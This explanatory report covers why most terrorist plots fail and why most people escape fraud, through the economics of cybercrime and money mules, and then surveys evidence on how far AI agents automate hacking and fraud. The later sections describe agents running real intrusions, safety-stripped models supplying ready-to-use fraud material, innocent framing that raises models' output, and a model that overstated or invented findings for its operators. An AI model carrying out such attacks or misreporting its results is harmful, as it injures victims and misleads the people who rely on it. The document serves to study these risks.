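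Stings also give a rough idea of what happens when someone removes an obstacle. The informant provides company and encouragement, and the undercover officer may provide what looks like a weapon. In most of START's 12 plots that ran to the final moment under observation, the plotters went ahead once they had this help. So some people with violent intentions lack the means but will use them if someone offers them. But stings also involve persuasion, so these cases cannot show how many people would have gone ahead with practical help alone.

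One case in Gruenewald and colleagues shows how hard it can be to say what ended a plot. A 20-year-old student discussed an attack on the Los Angeles subway, and one of the friends he had made online was an FBI informant. He dropped the plan when the arrest of an unrelated plotter frightened him, and agents later arrested him as he tried to travel to Syria. He said he would not have tried to go without the informant's encouragement. The subway plot counts as a failure under START's definition because he changed his mind, but he did so because he feared exposure.

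### Europe and other ideologies

START's brief covers one ideology in one country, where the police use stings heavily. In *Foiled plots*, a lecture published by the University of Oslo, the Norwegian researcher Petter Nesser compared jihadist plots in Europe and the United States. About 75 per cent of the American plots never became attacks, compared with about 50 per cent of the European ones. In Britain 74 per cent of plots were foiled, and in France 41 per cent. Nesser counts a plot as foiled if it ends before launch for any reason, including the plotters' own mistakes, though he says security services are the usual cause. His figures are therefore not directly comparable with START's.

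The large difference between Britain and France is hard to explain by the plotters' skill alone, and may also reflect police resources, the law, the mix of plots or how each country reports them. Nesser and his colleague Thomas Hegghammer looked at several explanations without reaching a firm conclusion.

The European evidence does support START on lone attackers. Nesser cites a 2016 study by his institute, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, which found that single jihadists went undetected in 57 per cent of cases and groups in 26 per cent. Nesser (2024), in *Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)*, adds that counting only launched attacks would miss 58.2 per cent of jihadist attack activity in Western Europe. Such a count suggests a trend towards small attacks by individuals, but only because it leaves out the large attacks that networks kept planning and the authorities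 foiled.

There is less data on other ideologies. Europol, the European Union's police agency, collects figures on them from member states. Its *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report (EU TE-SAT) 2026* (2026) lists 45 attacks in 2025, of which 22 were completed, 20 were foiled and 3 failed. The key figures also appear in World Border Congress' *When violence shapes identities in a larger pool of perpetrators* (2026). Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report (EU TE-SAT) 2025* (2025) lists 34 completed, 19 foiled and 5 failed attacks in 2024. As in the American data, several times as many attacks were foiled as failed in both years, but a much larger share were completed.

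The outcomes in 2025 differed by ideology. According to the Europol excerpt in *Here is the full report* (2026), left-wing and anarchist attackers completed 11 of their 12 attacks, mostly against buildings or vehicles, and hurt nobody. The authorities foiled four of the five right-wing attacks. The country figures in the Irish Examiner's *Europol report warns of 'new phase' of terrorism hitting EU* (2026) imply that nine or ten of the 24 jihadist attacks were completed. One year's numbers are too small to rank the ideologies. The right-wing figures also seem inconsistent with Nesser's view that the authorities stop fewer right-wing plots than jihadist ones. The left-wing figures suggest that attacks on property may be completed more often because they need less preparation or attract less police attention.

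### Attempts that leave no record

All these datasets record plots only after someone has overcome some obstacles. Gruenewald and colleagues include a plot only if prosecutors have indicted someone and at least one plotter has taken a concrete step, such as buying weapons. Nesser requires good evidence on at least two of three points: the perpetrator, the target and the preparations. These rules keep out idle talk and government exaggeration, but they also leave out anyone who thought about an attack, found it too difficult and told nobody.

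Many people may never form a plot because they lack the skill to carry it out. Schuurman and colleagues argue that most people cannot stay motivated without some sense that the act is feasible. Their timelines suggest that some lone actors collected the means before deciding what to do with them, so feeling capable may come before a definite intention. If that is right, a lack of skill mainly prevents plots from forming, and researchers can see only the rest of its effect, in the 16 START cases involving the plotters' own failure.

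Early arrests also hide how many plots would have failed on their own. Of START's 114 plots, 44 ended while the plotters were communicating their intent or trying to acquire the means, and nobody can know how many of those would have failed later. Researchers who compare foiled plots with failed ones are therefore comparing an outcome that can happen at any stage with one that mostly shows up late.

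Practical obstacles can also make an attack smaller without preventing it. Only 35 per cent of the lone actors studied by Schuurman and colleagues had taken firearms training, although information was missing for 29 per cent. Schuurman and colleagues think limited expertise may help explain why lone attacks have tended to kill fewer people than group attacks (0.62 per incident compared with about 1.60 in research they cite). In the United States the pattern is reversed, perhaps because guns are easier to get. If an attacker settles for a simpler attack because the original idea was too hard, the attack still counts as a success in the data.

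These gaps can change research conclusions. Hegghammer and Ketchley (2023), in *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism*, found that common ways of predicting terrorism can give different results depending on whether researchers count attacks or plots, and that adjusting for the strength of a country's security services did not solve the problem. Counting plots is more complete, but it still misses anything that happened before the first recorded step.

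Studying people who never took that step requires a different kind of sample. Schuurman and Carthy used half of a dataset of 103 people who became involved in terrorist violence and 103 who held extremist views but did not. Its 159 variables mainly cover upbringing, social surroundings and the course of radicalisation. Such a comparison could show how much the difficulty of an attack deters people if researchers also asked the second group whether they had ever considered one and what had put them off.

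## Why are most people never hacked or defrauded?

Few people are victims of terrorism because terrorists are rare. It is harder to explain why so few people lose money to hackers and fraudsters, because criminals anywhere can reach most of the world online and many users neglect basic precautions. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimates that there were 4.2 million frauds against people in England and Wales in the year to March 2025, up 31 per cent on the year before, and about 692,000 incidents of computer misuse. Even if every fraud had a different victim, fewer than one adult in ten would have been defrauded that year.

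The word "never" in this section's title is too strong. If fraud happened at random at that rate, most adults would be victims within ten years, and the ONS lists fraud as one of the exceptions to a general fall in crime over the past decade. The better question is why careless people get through a typical year unharmed when many known attacks would work on them.

### What an attack has to earn

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues on economic grounds in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (2014) that attackers are too few to try every attack on every user. The internet had two billion users at the time, so even two million criminals would have been outnumbered a thousand to one. The internet therefore doesn't fit the model security experts often use, in which one attacker tries everything against one target until something works, and the target has to block every possible attack.

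An attacker who wants money gives up when an attack stops being profitable. Herley's condition is that the average gain must exceed the average cost, or E{G} − C > 0. The average gain includes failed attempts, and the cost includes finding victims and turning access into money as well as the attack itself. Suppose a trick earns £1,000 from one person in 500. That is £2 per attempt, so the trick loses money if each attempt costs £3.

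Herley considers the time, effort and money an attack requires to be the main limit on attackers. If any attack required none of these, he argues, criminals would use it on everyone all the time, and people would ask why there was so little spam. Much of this limit is natural friction, such as the hours a swindler spends on research.

### Attacks that scale and attacks that don't

A scalable attack is one whose total cost rises much more slowly than the number of people attacked. In Herley's notation, where C(N) is the cost of attacking N people, C(2N) is far less than 2C(N). Mass phishing emails and self-spreading viruses are examples. The cost of a non-scalable attack grows in proportion to the number of targets. Guessing passwords from the names of people's dogs is non-scalable because the attacker has to find out each dog's name. Some frauds start out scalable and then become non-scalable.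 An email from a supposed Nigerian prince goes out to millions of people at almost no cost, but once somebody replies, a swindler has to spend time persuading them.

Criminals can't hide scalable attacks. A message that reaches millions of people also reaches security companies, which learn to block it, and rival criminals, who copy it. Scalable attacks are also a minority of the attacks that are technically possible, because an attack that requires any work on individual victims doesn't scale.

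Non-scalable attacks reach far fewer people, so each victim has to be worth more. In an earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley notes that fewer than 2 per cent of people in the United States have above-average wealth, because a small number of very rich people pull the average up. An attacker who selects victims by wealth will ignore almost everyone. Most people therefore face many crude attacks that defenders already recognise, but hardly any of the careful ones that might work.

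### Finding someone worth attacking

An attacker who spends effort on each victim also has to choose whom to attack. The attacker can't easily tell who will fall for a trick and also have money to extract, so has to rely on visible signs, such as a person's occupation or postcode.

Let d be the share of people who are worth attacking, T the share of attacks that must pay off, and k how many times as common the signs are among worthwhile targets as among everyone else. By Bayes' theorem, when d is small, the chance that a person with the signs is worth attacking is roughly k times d. That chance must be at least T, so k must be at least about T/d. In Herley's example, 1 person in 10,000 is worth attacking and 1 attack in 20 must pay off, so the signs must be about 500 times as common among worthwhile targets.

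In a city of a million people, for instance, 100 would be worth attacking. If half of them show the signs, the attacker can find 50 and can afford 1,000 attacks in total. The attacker can therefore afford to attack everyone who shows the signs only if no more than 950 of the other 999,900 residents show them too, which is fewer than one in a thousand.

Few methods of sorting people are that good. Herley cites figures for mammograms, which flagged 94 per cent of women with breast cancer and 6.5 per cent of women without it. Women with cancer were therefore 14.5 times as likely to be flagged, a ratio that took decades of research on millions of cases to reach. An attacker can get a higher ratio by choosing only people with the strongest signs of being worthwhile targets, but will then miss most of the others worth attacking. The attacker also needs a good number of past victims to learn which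 signs matter, and can't easily find those victims without already knowing the signs.

The required factor depends on what an attempt costs. Suppose, using figures that aren't Herley's, that a success is worth $2,000 after the expense of getting the money out. If each attempt costs $100, the attacker breaks even when 1 in 20 succeeds. If the cost falls to $10, 1 in 200 is enough, and the factor drops from 500 to 50. In the imaginary city, the attacker could afford 10,000 attacks to find the same 50 people, and could choose targets by signs that one in a hundred ordinary residents also shows. Cheaper attempts would probably also make more people worth attacking. If the share worth attacking rose to 1 in 1,000, the required factor would be only 5, well below that of a mammogram.

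Defenders can make genuine targets a smaller share of the total by adding decoys. The fictitious organisations that Talos suggested as a defence against fake payment requests would work this way. Defenders may need many decoys, however. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) simulated scammers who could not be sure whether they were talking to a victim or to an AI agent posing as one. The scammers began to lose money on average only when decoys made up between 55 and 60 per cent of their contacts. The exact threshold depends on the payoffs the researchers assumed.

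### Why access is not money

An attacker who has somebody's bank password still has to get the money out. According to Florêncio and Herley (2010), in *Phishing and Money Mules*, this is the hard part, because banks can reverse most transfers once they learn of a fraud. They reason from an American rule that makes banks refund consumers for most unauthorised transfers. If customers could easily make untraceable, irreversible transfers, dishonest ones could send their savings to themselves, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks could not afford this, so they must have made such transfers difficult, which also obstructs thieves.

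Thieves get round the problem with money mules. A mule receives stolen money in their own account and forwards it in a form that the bank can't reverse, minus a commission. Many mules believe they are doing a real job. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, show who loses from a $9,000 theft:

| | Before the bank discovers the fraud | After the refund and reversal |
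|---|---|---|
| Account holder | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The thief has in effect robbed the mule, or the bank if the mule can't repay. A mule is useful only once or twice before the reversals begin, so the thief needs a steady supply of new ones, whereas software can steal passwords by the hundred thousand. Florêncio and Herley quote a Cisco estimate that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen logins for every available mule. They suggest that the supply of mules limits fraud much more than the supply of passwords does. If they are right, stealing fewer passwords might not reduce fraud at all until passwords became scarcer than mules.

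Their evidence from reversed thefts is more direct than their evidence from the prices of stolen logins. Sellers offer these logins for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts, in one case $500 for logins to accounts holding $10 million. But these are asking prices, and the researchers know of no published observation of a completed sale. In earlier work they had also explained the low prices differently, by the number of sellers who cheat their customers. As for reversals, banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of the $5 million stolen in five thefts from American organisations reported by the journalist Brian Krebs, but five publicised cases are not a representative sample.

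*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026) argues that organised fraudsters can't combine large scale, low cost and many separate ways to take the money out. He and Loh work at Grab, a ride-hailing and payments company in south-east Asia. Fake customer accounts get cheaper in bulk, but every merchant account, bank card or mule needs its own recruitment or identity check, so fraudsters reuse a few of them. In one case of promotion abuse, He and Loh took a warning sign that was right only 16 per cent of the time and looked for merchants where it was concentrated. This raised its accuracy above 91 per cent while still catching nearly all the known fraudsters, which would be hard to do if the fraudsters had spread their takings across many merchants.

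Criminals still use money mules. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026) reports more than 13,000 British cases linked to them in the first half of the year, up 69 per cent. Better detection and a change in reporting explain some of the rise, so it can't show whether recruiting mules has become easier.

Bank protection has weakened in one important way since 2010, because criminals increasingly persuade victims to make the payment themselves. The bank sees a genuine customer on the usual device, and fast payment systems leave little time to stop the money. Satyam and colleagues cite a US Senate investigation of the three largest banks that own Zelle, an American payment service. In 2023 these banks refunded only 12 per cent of such cases. They refunded 38 per cent of unauthorised transfers, down from 62 per cent in 2019. Florêncio and Herley had unauthorised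 transfers in mind when they claimed that American consumers get their money back, and that claim now looks too confident. The thief still has to move the money on before anyone freezes it, usually through money mules.

### The industrial attacks that did not come

A weakness of Herley's theory is that almost any attack that hasn't happened can be explained afterward as unprofitable. The theory is more convincing when researchers can check attackers' interest separately. A study led from the University of Cambridge did this for industrial control devices, the small computers that run machinery and building systems. Researchers had warned for nearly a decade that criminals would attack the many devices connected directly to the internet, often without a password.

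Dodson, Beresford and Thomas (2020), in *When will my PLC support Mirai?*, tracked more than 10,000 of these devices over four years and found that the number online was growing. The devices were technically easy targets, since most stayed at the same internet address for long periods and fewer than a quarter ever received a software update.

The researchers then looked for attackers. A security company ran 120 decoy devices in 22 countries and recorded about 80,000 contacts in a year. About 1,000 of these tried to change how the equipment behaved, but all but nine of those came from variants of Mirai, a program that takes over ordinary routers and webcams. The researchers also searched 70 million posts on cybercrime forums and found fewer than 30 relevant discussions. Public forums reveal little about governments or closed groups, and the search excluded posts that were not in English, but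 both searches suggest that ordinary criminals had little interest in this equipment.

Dodson and colleagues explain the lack of attacks mainly by what attackers would have to spend and what they could gain. The devices come from dozens of manufacturers, and the largest group from any one manufacturer numbered under 10,000, compared with 2.5 billion Android devices. Developing an attack takes specialist knowledge and expensive equipment. Locking a device might also earn the attacker nothing, because a factory could treat it as broken and carry on. Dodson and colleagues expected criminals to become more interested as manufacturers adopted common software and more powerful hardware. That forecast is a better test of their explanation than the lack of attacks, which they already knew about.

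### What the theory predicts about AI

Attackers have had to choose between putting a lot of effort into one valuable target and sending the same generic attack to millions, because tailoring an attack to each of a million people would have cost more than it earned. A language model can do the tailoring, so Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) predict in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that some attacks will become both tailored and widespread. Ordinary people and small organisations, like the sports club in Talos's example, would then lose the protection of not being worth a criminal's time.

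Carlini and colleagues also expect cheaper models to make software with few users worth attacking. Such software is often easier to break into than popular software, but finding a flaw in a program with 10,000 users has not been a thousand times cheaper than finding one in a program with 10 million, so attackers have concentrated on popular programs. Model errors would not change the economics much, because an attacker who loses one attempt in ten to them loses only about a tenth of the income. The researchers found some tailored attacks still too expensive to run widely in early 2025, but their prediction only requires models to keep getting cheaper.

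Even if AI lets scammers send many more personal messages, they still need bank accounts to receive the money, and AI may not make those accounts easier to get. In a simulation, Satyam and colleagues gave a scammer 50 mule accounts and varied the number of people contacted each day. With eight times as many contacts, the scammer ran out of accounts in about two hours instead of sixteen, even though individual conversations were no more successful. The researchers acknowledge that this result follows from their assumption that mules are expensive to replace, so it illustrates the argument but doesn't test it.

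The bottleneck in cashing out also complicates the prediction that AI will make smaller victims worth attacking. If money mules are scarce and stolen logins are plentiful, a thief will use the mules on the accounts with the most money, and more logins would only give the thief a better choice of accounts. Small victims become worthwhile only if cashing out also costs little for each one. The prediction is therefore stronger for frauds in which victims send the money themselves than for thefts from bank accounts.

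Competition among attackers may also reduce some of their gains. Florêncio and Herley note that newcomers keep arriving as long as a crime is profitable, which lowers the average return and prompts better defences. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, reports signs of this in crowded markets with much lower profits per sale. It also finds little evidence so far that generative AI has made a significant difference.

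### Attackers the theory fits badly

Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the owner pays, has changed the cash-out problem since Herley wrote in 2014. Victims pay the attacker directly, usually in cryptocurrency, so there is no bank transfer to reverse. Herley mentioned ransomware only as a possible strategy that worked best on people without backups, and he thought bank passwords were the most promising thing to steal from consumers. He and Loh accept that their argument weakens where criminals can exchange cryptocurrency without proper checks.

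The rest of the theory still applies to ransomware. Gangs needed skilled teams and pursued prominent victims rather than large numbers of them, and average payouts were above $2 million by 2025, according to *Ransomware 3.0* (2025). The paper argues that automation would make it profitable to attack smaller victims too. That prediction probably deserves more attention for ransomware than for the other crimes discussed here, because refunds and a shortage of money mules offer little protection against it.

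Herley limits his argument to attackers who want money. For someone who wants to spy, embarrass or destroy, breaking into a system may be enough. Florêncio and Herley suggest that the shift from hacking for sport to hacking for profit was good news, because it drew hackers towards banks, which have centuries of experience with fraud. Breaking things is much easier than getting away with money. Easier access therefore helps a destructive attacker more than a thief, who still has to cash out.

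Governments are the clearest case, as recent attacks on industrial devices show. In April 2026, the FBI and other American agencies warned in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) that attackers linked to Iran were exploiting industrial controllers connected to the internet. These included controllers made by Allen-Bradley, the largest group in the Cambridge study. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Federal Agencies Warn of Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploiting Internet-Facing Operational Technology Devices* (2026), notes that several organisations suffered disruption and financial losses. The US cybersecurity agency CISA later announced an update to the warning, which described the activity as ongoing. Dodson and colleagues had explained that criminals left these devices alone because the payoff was doubtful,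 but that does not deter an attacker whose aim is disruption.

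## Which steps of hacking and fraud do AI agents already carry out?

AI helps an attacker most when it takes over a step that used to require a lot of time, expertise or equipment, and helps little when it only speeds up a step that was already quick. Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, used this idea to decide which abilities to test in its models. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the time, expertise and equipment needed for complex attacks have largely restricted them to well-funded groups. They think the main danger of advanced AI in hacking is that it could sharply reduce these requirements.

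### Where the costs lie

The researchers began with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat analysts had catalogued. These records show what attackers wanted help with, but not whether their attacks worked. The researchers used them, along with reports on past breaches, to choose seven typical attack chains, including phishing, malware and floods of traffic that knock a service offline. They then divided each chain into the seven stages of Lockheed Martin's kill chain.

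Rodriguez and colleagues studied 13 very damaging attacks from 2010 onwards to find which stages were costly. Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated the working days and money an average Google specialist would need to repeat each stage without AI. The researchers valued the time at $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least a tenth of the total cost.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of the cost |
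|---|---|---|
| Preparing the malicious software | 9 | 36% |
| Researching the target | 7 | 19% |
| Achieving the aim, such as copying data | 5 | 18% |
| Exploiting a weakness to get in | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Controlling the attack from outside | 3 | 6% |
| Installing lasting access | 2 | 3% |

Research and preparation, which happen before anything reaches the victim, together took about 55 per cent of the cost. Defenders see little of this work, so practical obstacles have probably limited it more than any defence has. The figure for achieving the attacker's aim depends heavily on one case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, and falls to 11 per cent without it.

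These estimates are for famous attacks, several by governments, and for a specialist with skills that most criminals lack. A beginner would probably find breaking in much harder than the table suggests. Neither the survey nor the kill chain covers cashing out.

### From failing the tests to passing them

Rodriguez and colleagues then selected 50 unpublished hacking challenges that tested the skills needed at the bottlenecks. In each one, the model had to find a piece of text hidden in a test system. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model of the time, solved 11: both trivial challenges, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones.

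The model did best at avoiding detection, with a 40 per cent success rate, and worst at exploiting software flaws, with about 6 per cent. It made small errors in its commands, fell back on generic strategies and got stuck trying minor variations of the same idea. The researchers concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers work faster and at larger scale, rather than giving them new abilities.

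Two studies by the research organisation RAND show that this score is now out of date. The first, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), tested people who had up to eight hours and the help of leading chatbots from August 2025. The improvement from AI was not statistically significant, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges, even among participants with a technical background.

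For the second study, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to a coding agent running Anthropic models available in April 2026. The agent solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the person supervising had little to do except deal with frozen processes.

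The later study used newer models, and its agent carried out the work itself instead of advising a person. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes, but the second probably matters a great deal, because an agent also does the trial and error that a chatbot leaves to the user.

The test systems were easier targets than a well-run company's systems, because they had known weaknesses and nobody was defending them. In one case an agent built on progress that a different model had already made, so some of the reported times and costs may be too low for an attempt from scratch. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, who may have AI of their own. They still think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people will be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already.

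Developers have released stronger models since April, so RAND's results are a minimum for what agents can do at the end of 2026. By April, Anthropic had already built the more capable Claude Mythos Preview but restricted access to it. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), written for Anthropic, puts that model's ability to find and exploit software flaws close to that of the most skilled human researchers.

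### How much a beginner gains

Solving a challenge alone is different from helping a person get further than they otherwise would. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, measured how much models from mid-2025 helped "script kiddies", unskilled and opportunistic attackers who traditionally rely on programs written by others. The researchers designed eight tasks that a novice might realistically attempt, divided each into steps that looked harmless on their own, and had experts check that the steps were feasible.

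The researchers first tested ten models without human participants. The models rarely refused the individual steps, although they recognised the safety concerns when asked about them separately. Most also produced complete, working code.

In the second part, 38 novices made 101 attempts at the tasks, some with AI-generated code and some with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. A separate task-by-task comparison also favoured those with the code, but the result was not statistically significant, which Che and colleagues attribute to the small number of tasks.

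The weaker participants gained most. Among people who completed tasks in both conditions, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47 per cent of the gap to the top performers. Some of that gain may be due to chance, because people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time, with or without help. It is still plausible that the least skilled people benefit most, because the tool supplies skill they lack.

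RAND's participants had chatbots from about the same time and gained no measurable advantage. The two results are compatible because Che and colleagues chose tasks within a novice's reach, where getting one more step to work could make a visible difference. Some of RAND's challenges were too hard to solve with advice alone. Chatbots therefore seem to have first reduced the easiest obstacles, and agents have since reduced some of the harder ones.

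### Advice on fraud

Fraud usually requires less technical skill than hacking, but more work persuading the victim. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) studied fraud for the AI Security Institute, a British government body, in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*. They chose scenarios involving romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives, and checked them with law enforcement and policy experts.

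The researchers divided each fraud into six stages: planning, gathering information, faking an identity, engaging the victim, avoiding detection and reaching more people. They wrote two questions for each stage, so each test was a conversation of 12 questions. Some versions stated the criminal purpose, while others gave an innocent reason for asking. The researchers also varied how skilled the criminal appeared to be.

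The researchers put the questions to 14 models and collected 20,088 responses. Another AI model graded each response on two six-point scales, one for how ready the material was for a criminal to use and one for how far the information went beyond what a web search would provide.

On the first scale, 88.5 per cent of responses scored one or two, meaning a refusal or only generic information, and on the second, 67.5 per cent did. Only 5.6 per cent of responses contained material that was at least ready to use. Giving an innocent reason for the request raised the average score by 0.86 points for usable material and 1.20 points for information, while the apparent skill of the criminal made little difference.

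These scores are low partly because the models refused requests they could have fulfilled. Two of the 14 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them outside the developer's control, and other people had altered them to remove their safety training. These two gave ready-to-use material in 22.5 per cent of responses. One of them was a small model, yet it had the highest predicted score for usable material of all 14. A criminal with an altered model wouldn't encounter most of the refusals that lowered the other models' scores.

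The study also measured the advice models gave, but a lack of advice may not be what limits most fraud. A romance scammer can learn the basic method quickly, but may then have to spend weeks chatting with each victim. An AI that took over the chatting would save far more time than one that explained how to do it. Very few responses earned the two highest grades on the scale for usable material, which required the model to build tools that could carry out tasks. But the tests posed fixed questions and did not test agents, so they are weak evidence about how much of a fraud an agent could run.

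Mai and colleagues point out other limits. They tested only text, although much of the reported fraud involving AI uses fake images or video. Experts judged what a web search would have found, but nobody ran the searches. The researchers also tried only simple ways of getting past the models' safeguards.

Some direct evidence on deception comes from an experiment, cited by Mai and colleagues, in which phishing emails written by AI deceived 11 per cent of older volunteers. That would be a high success rate for emails that are so cheap to send, but getting a response is only the first step in most frauds.

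### What attackers ask for

Records of misuse can show which stages of an attack attackers want help with. Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared 13,873 observations with MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and found AI use in all 14 tactics it then listed.

The accounts mostly used AI early in an attack or to hide it. About 69 per cent used it to develop malicious software or other capabilities, and 84 per cent used it to avoid detection in some way. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 per cent, used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. These figures broadly match DeepMind's survey, in which preparing the software was the most expensive stage, so people seem to be using AI for the work that used to take them longest.

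The low figure for work inside networks is harder to interpret, because many of the 832 may never have got into a network and so had no reason to ask for help there. If only a hundred had got in, for example, the 54 who asked for help would be a majority. The researchers also chose accounts with enough detail to classify, and Anthropic can't see what the same people did with other companies' models or without AI.

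Use shifted somewhat towards later stages during the year. In the second six months, Guru and colleagues found 8.9 per cent more cases of looking for accounts on a compromised system than in the first, and 6.2 per cent more cases of automatically copying data out. Capability development fell by 12 per cent and phishing by 8.6 per cent. These changes are modest, and the most common uses remained much the same.

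Anthropic also gave each account a risk score, based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from about 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the increase. The scores measure how concerning a case is, not how likely an attack is to succeed, so successful attacks may not have grown at the same rate.

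The attackers' technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score. The typical account used AI for 16 techniques, a range that Guru and colleagues say might have suggested a well-resourced group five years earlier. This fits the idea that AI reduces the need for skill, but asking for help with 16 techniques doesn't prove that someone could use them all.

### Intrusions run by agents

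A few cases go well beyond requests for help. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and threaten to publish it. The agent helped break into networks, decide which data to take and work out how much money to demand, which was sometimes more than $500,000.

That November, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-backed group. MSSP Alert's *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026* reports that the group tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded a few times. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at four to six critical decision points in each attempt.

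People did the remaining 10 to 20 per cent, which included some of the most important work. They chose the targets, built the system that directed the agents and approved moves from one phase to the next. Anthropic said the model often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so somebody had to check the results. The percentage is a poor measure of human control because a one-minute decision can matter more than hours of searching.

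Guru and colleagues later compared this campaign with the other accounts. It had the highest possible risk score, but it used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk attackers had used at least as many. The campaign was unusual because the agents linked the stages together and made decisions along the way. A list of techniques would not show this difference, and ATT&CK did not yet have a category for it.

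Criminals with fewer resources have since used agents in a similar way. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, September 2026) describes a group that used AI to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in less than six hours. According to CyberInsider, a security news site, the attacker had compromised one organisation's cloud systems and gave the agents a prompt and a set of instructions. The agents then managed the search for weaknesses and dealt with errors without continuous human input. The campaign compromised thousands of login details belonging to other parties.

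Google's researchers said that the methods were not new and that the important change was how fast and independently the agents worked. The attacker still provided the plan. Thieves also still have to turn stolen login details into money. A shortage of money mules makes this hard in bank fraud, though a thief may be able to use or sell some kinds of access without a bank account.

Other groups in the report used AI for narrower tasks. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* describes state-linked groups that used it to research valuable targets, find email addresses and translate deceptive messages into local languages. Another Chinese group tried to design an agent that could study a target and decide what to do next, but CyberInsider reports that the group never got beyond attempts to build it.

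Finding a software flaw that nobody else knows about has long been one of the hardest parts of hacking. In May 2026 Google announced the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop a way to exploit such a flaw. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the plan. As of September, its researchers had still not seen AI carry out the whole process without human involvement, from finding an unknown flaw to exploiting it against a real target.

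Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) for November, subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold", describes attackers moving to autonomous systems made up of several agents. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers were using such systems to speed up multi-stage intrusions. This shows agents doing one of the most skilled steps in real attacks, turning a flaw into a working attack. It does not necessarily contradict what Google said in September, because an agent can do this without having discovered the flaw.

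JadePuffer, a ransomware attack from July 2026, has the strongest claim to full automation. Blackpoint Cyber's *The Script Kiddie Shortcut* calls a case from that month the first "purported" fully autonomous ransomware intrusion run by an agent. The qualifier is sensible because investigators usually reconstruct an attack from the traces it leaves, which may not show what a person did beforehand. The description also covers only the intrusion, so a person could still have chosen the aim, paid for the equipment and arranged to receive the ransom.

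### How much of this needed AI?

Blackpoint Cyber, a security company, says that in most documented cases attackers still use AI to work more efficiently rather than to run attacks fully autonomously. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a study of cybercrime forums, also found little evidence that generative AI had made a significant difference to crime. Companies tend to publish the most striking attacks, while forum research covers more ordinary criminals. The company reports and the forum research could both be right if a few attackers have moved much faster than the rest.

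A theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026 also gives reason for caution. The security news site The Record put the loss at about $6.3 billion in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (November 2026). According to Binance's own investigation, which the news site Futurism covered in November 2026, months of preparation included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) that the hijacked tool, which was Binance's own, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

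His view is one expert's reading of the case, and attackers may use AI for work that leaves no trace, such as preparing for an interview. But if he is right, a patient and well-funded group could still carry out an enormous theft mostly by older means. AI probably helps such a group less than it helps a small gang or a beginner, because the group already has the skill, time and people they lack.

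### Automation by stage

The ratings below are rough judgements based on these tests and cases. "Mostly automated" means agents or models can do most of the work with occasional human direction, not that most criminals use them that way. The fraud ratings are less certain than the hacking ratings, because the fraud tests assessed the advice models gave and few published cases describe an agent running a whole scam.

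| Stage | Current state | Basis for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the aim and approving major moves | Still human | People did both in the 2025 espionage campaign |
| Researching targets | Mostly automated | Agents ran searches for weaknesses, and state-linked groups used AI to profile people |
| Preparing software and messages | Mostly automated | This was among the commonest uses in the banned accounts, and models can write and translate messages |
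| Breaking in | Partly automated | Agents succeeded against undefended test systems and in some real attacks |
| Working inside a network | Partly automated | Agents did much of this in the espionage campaign, but few banned accounts used AI to move between machines |
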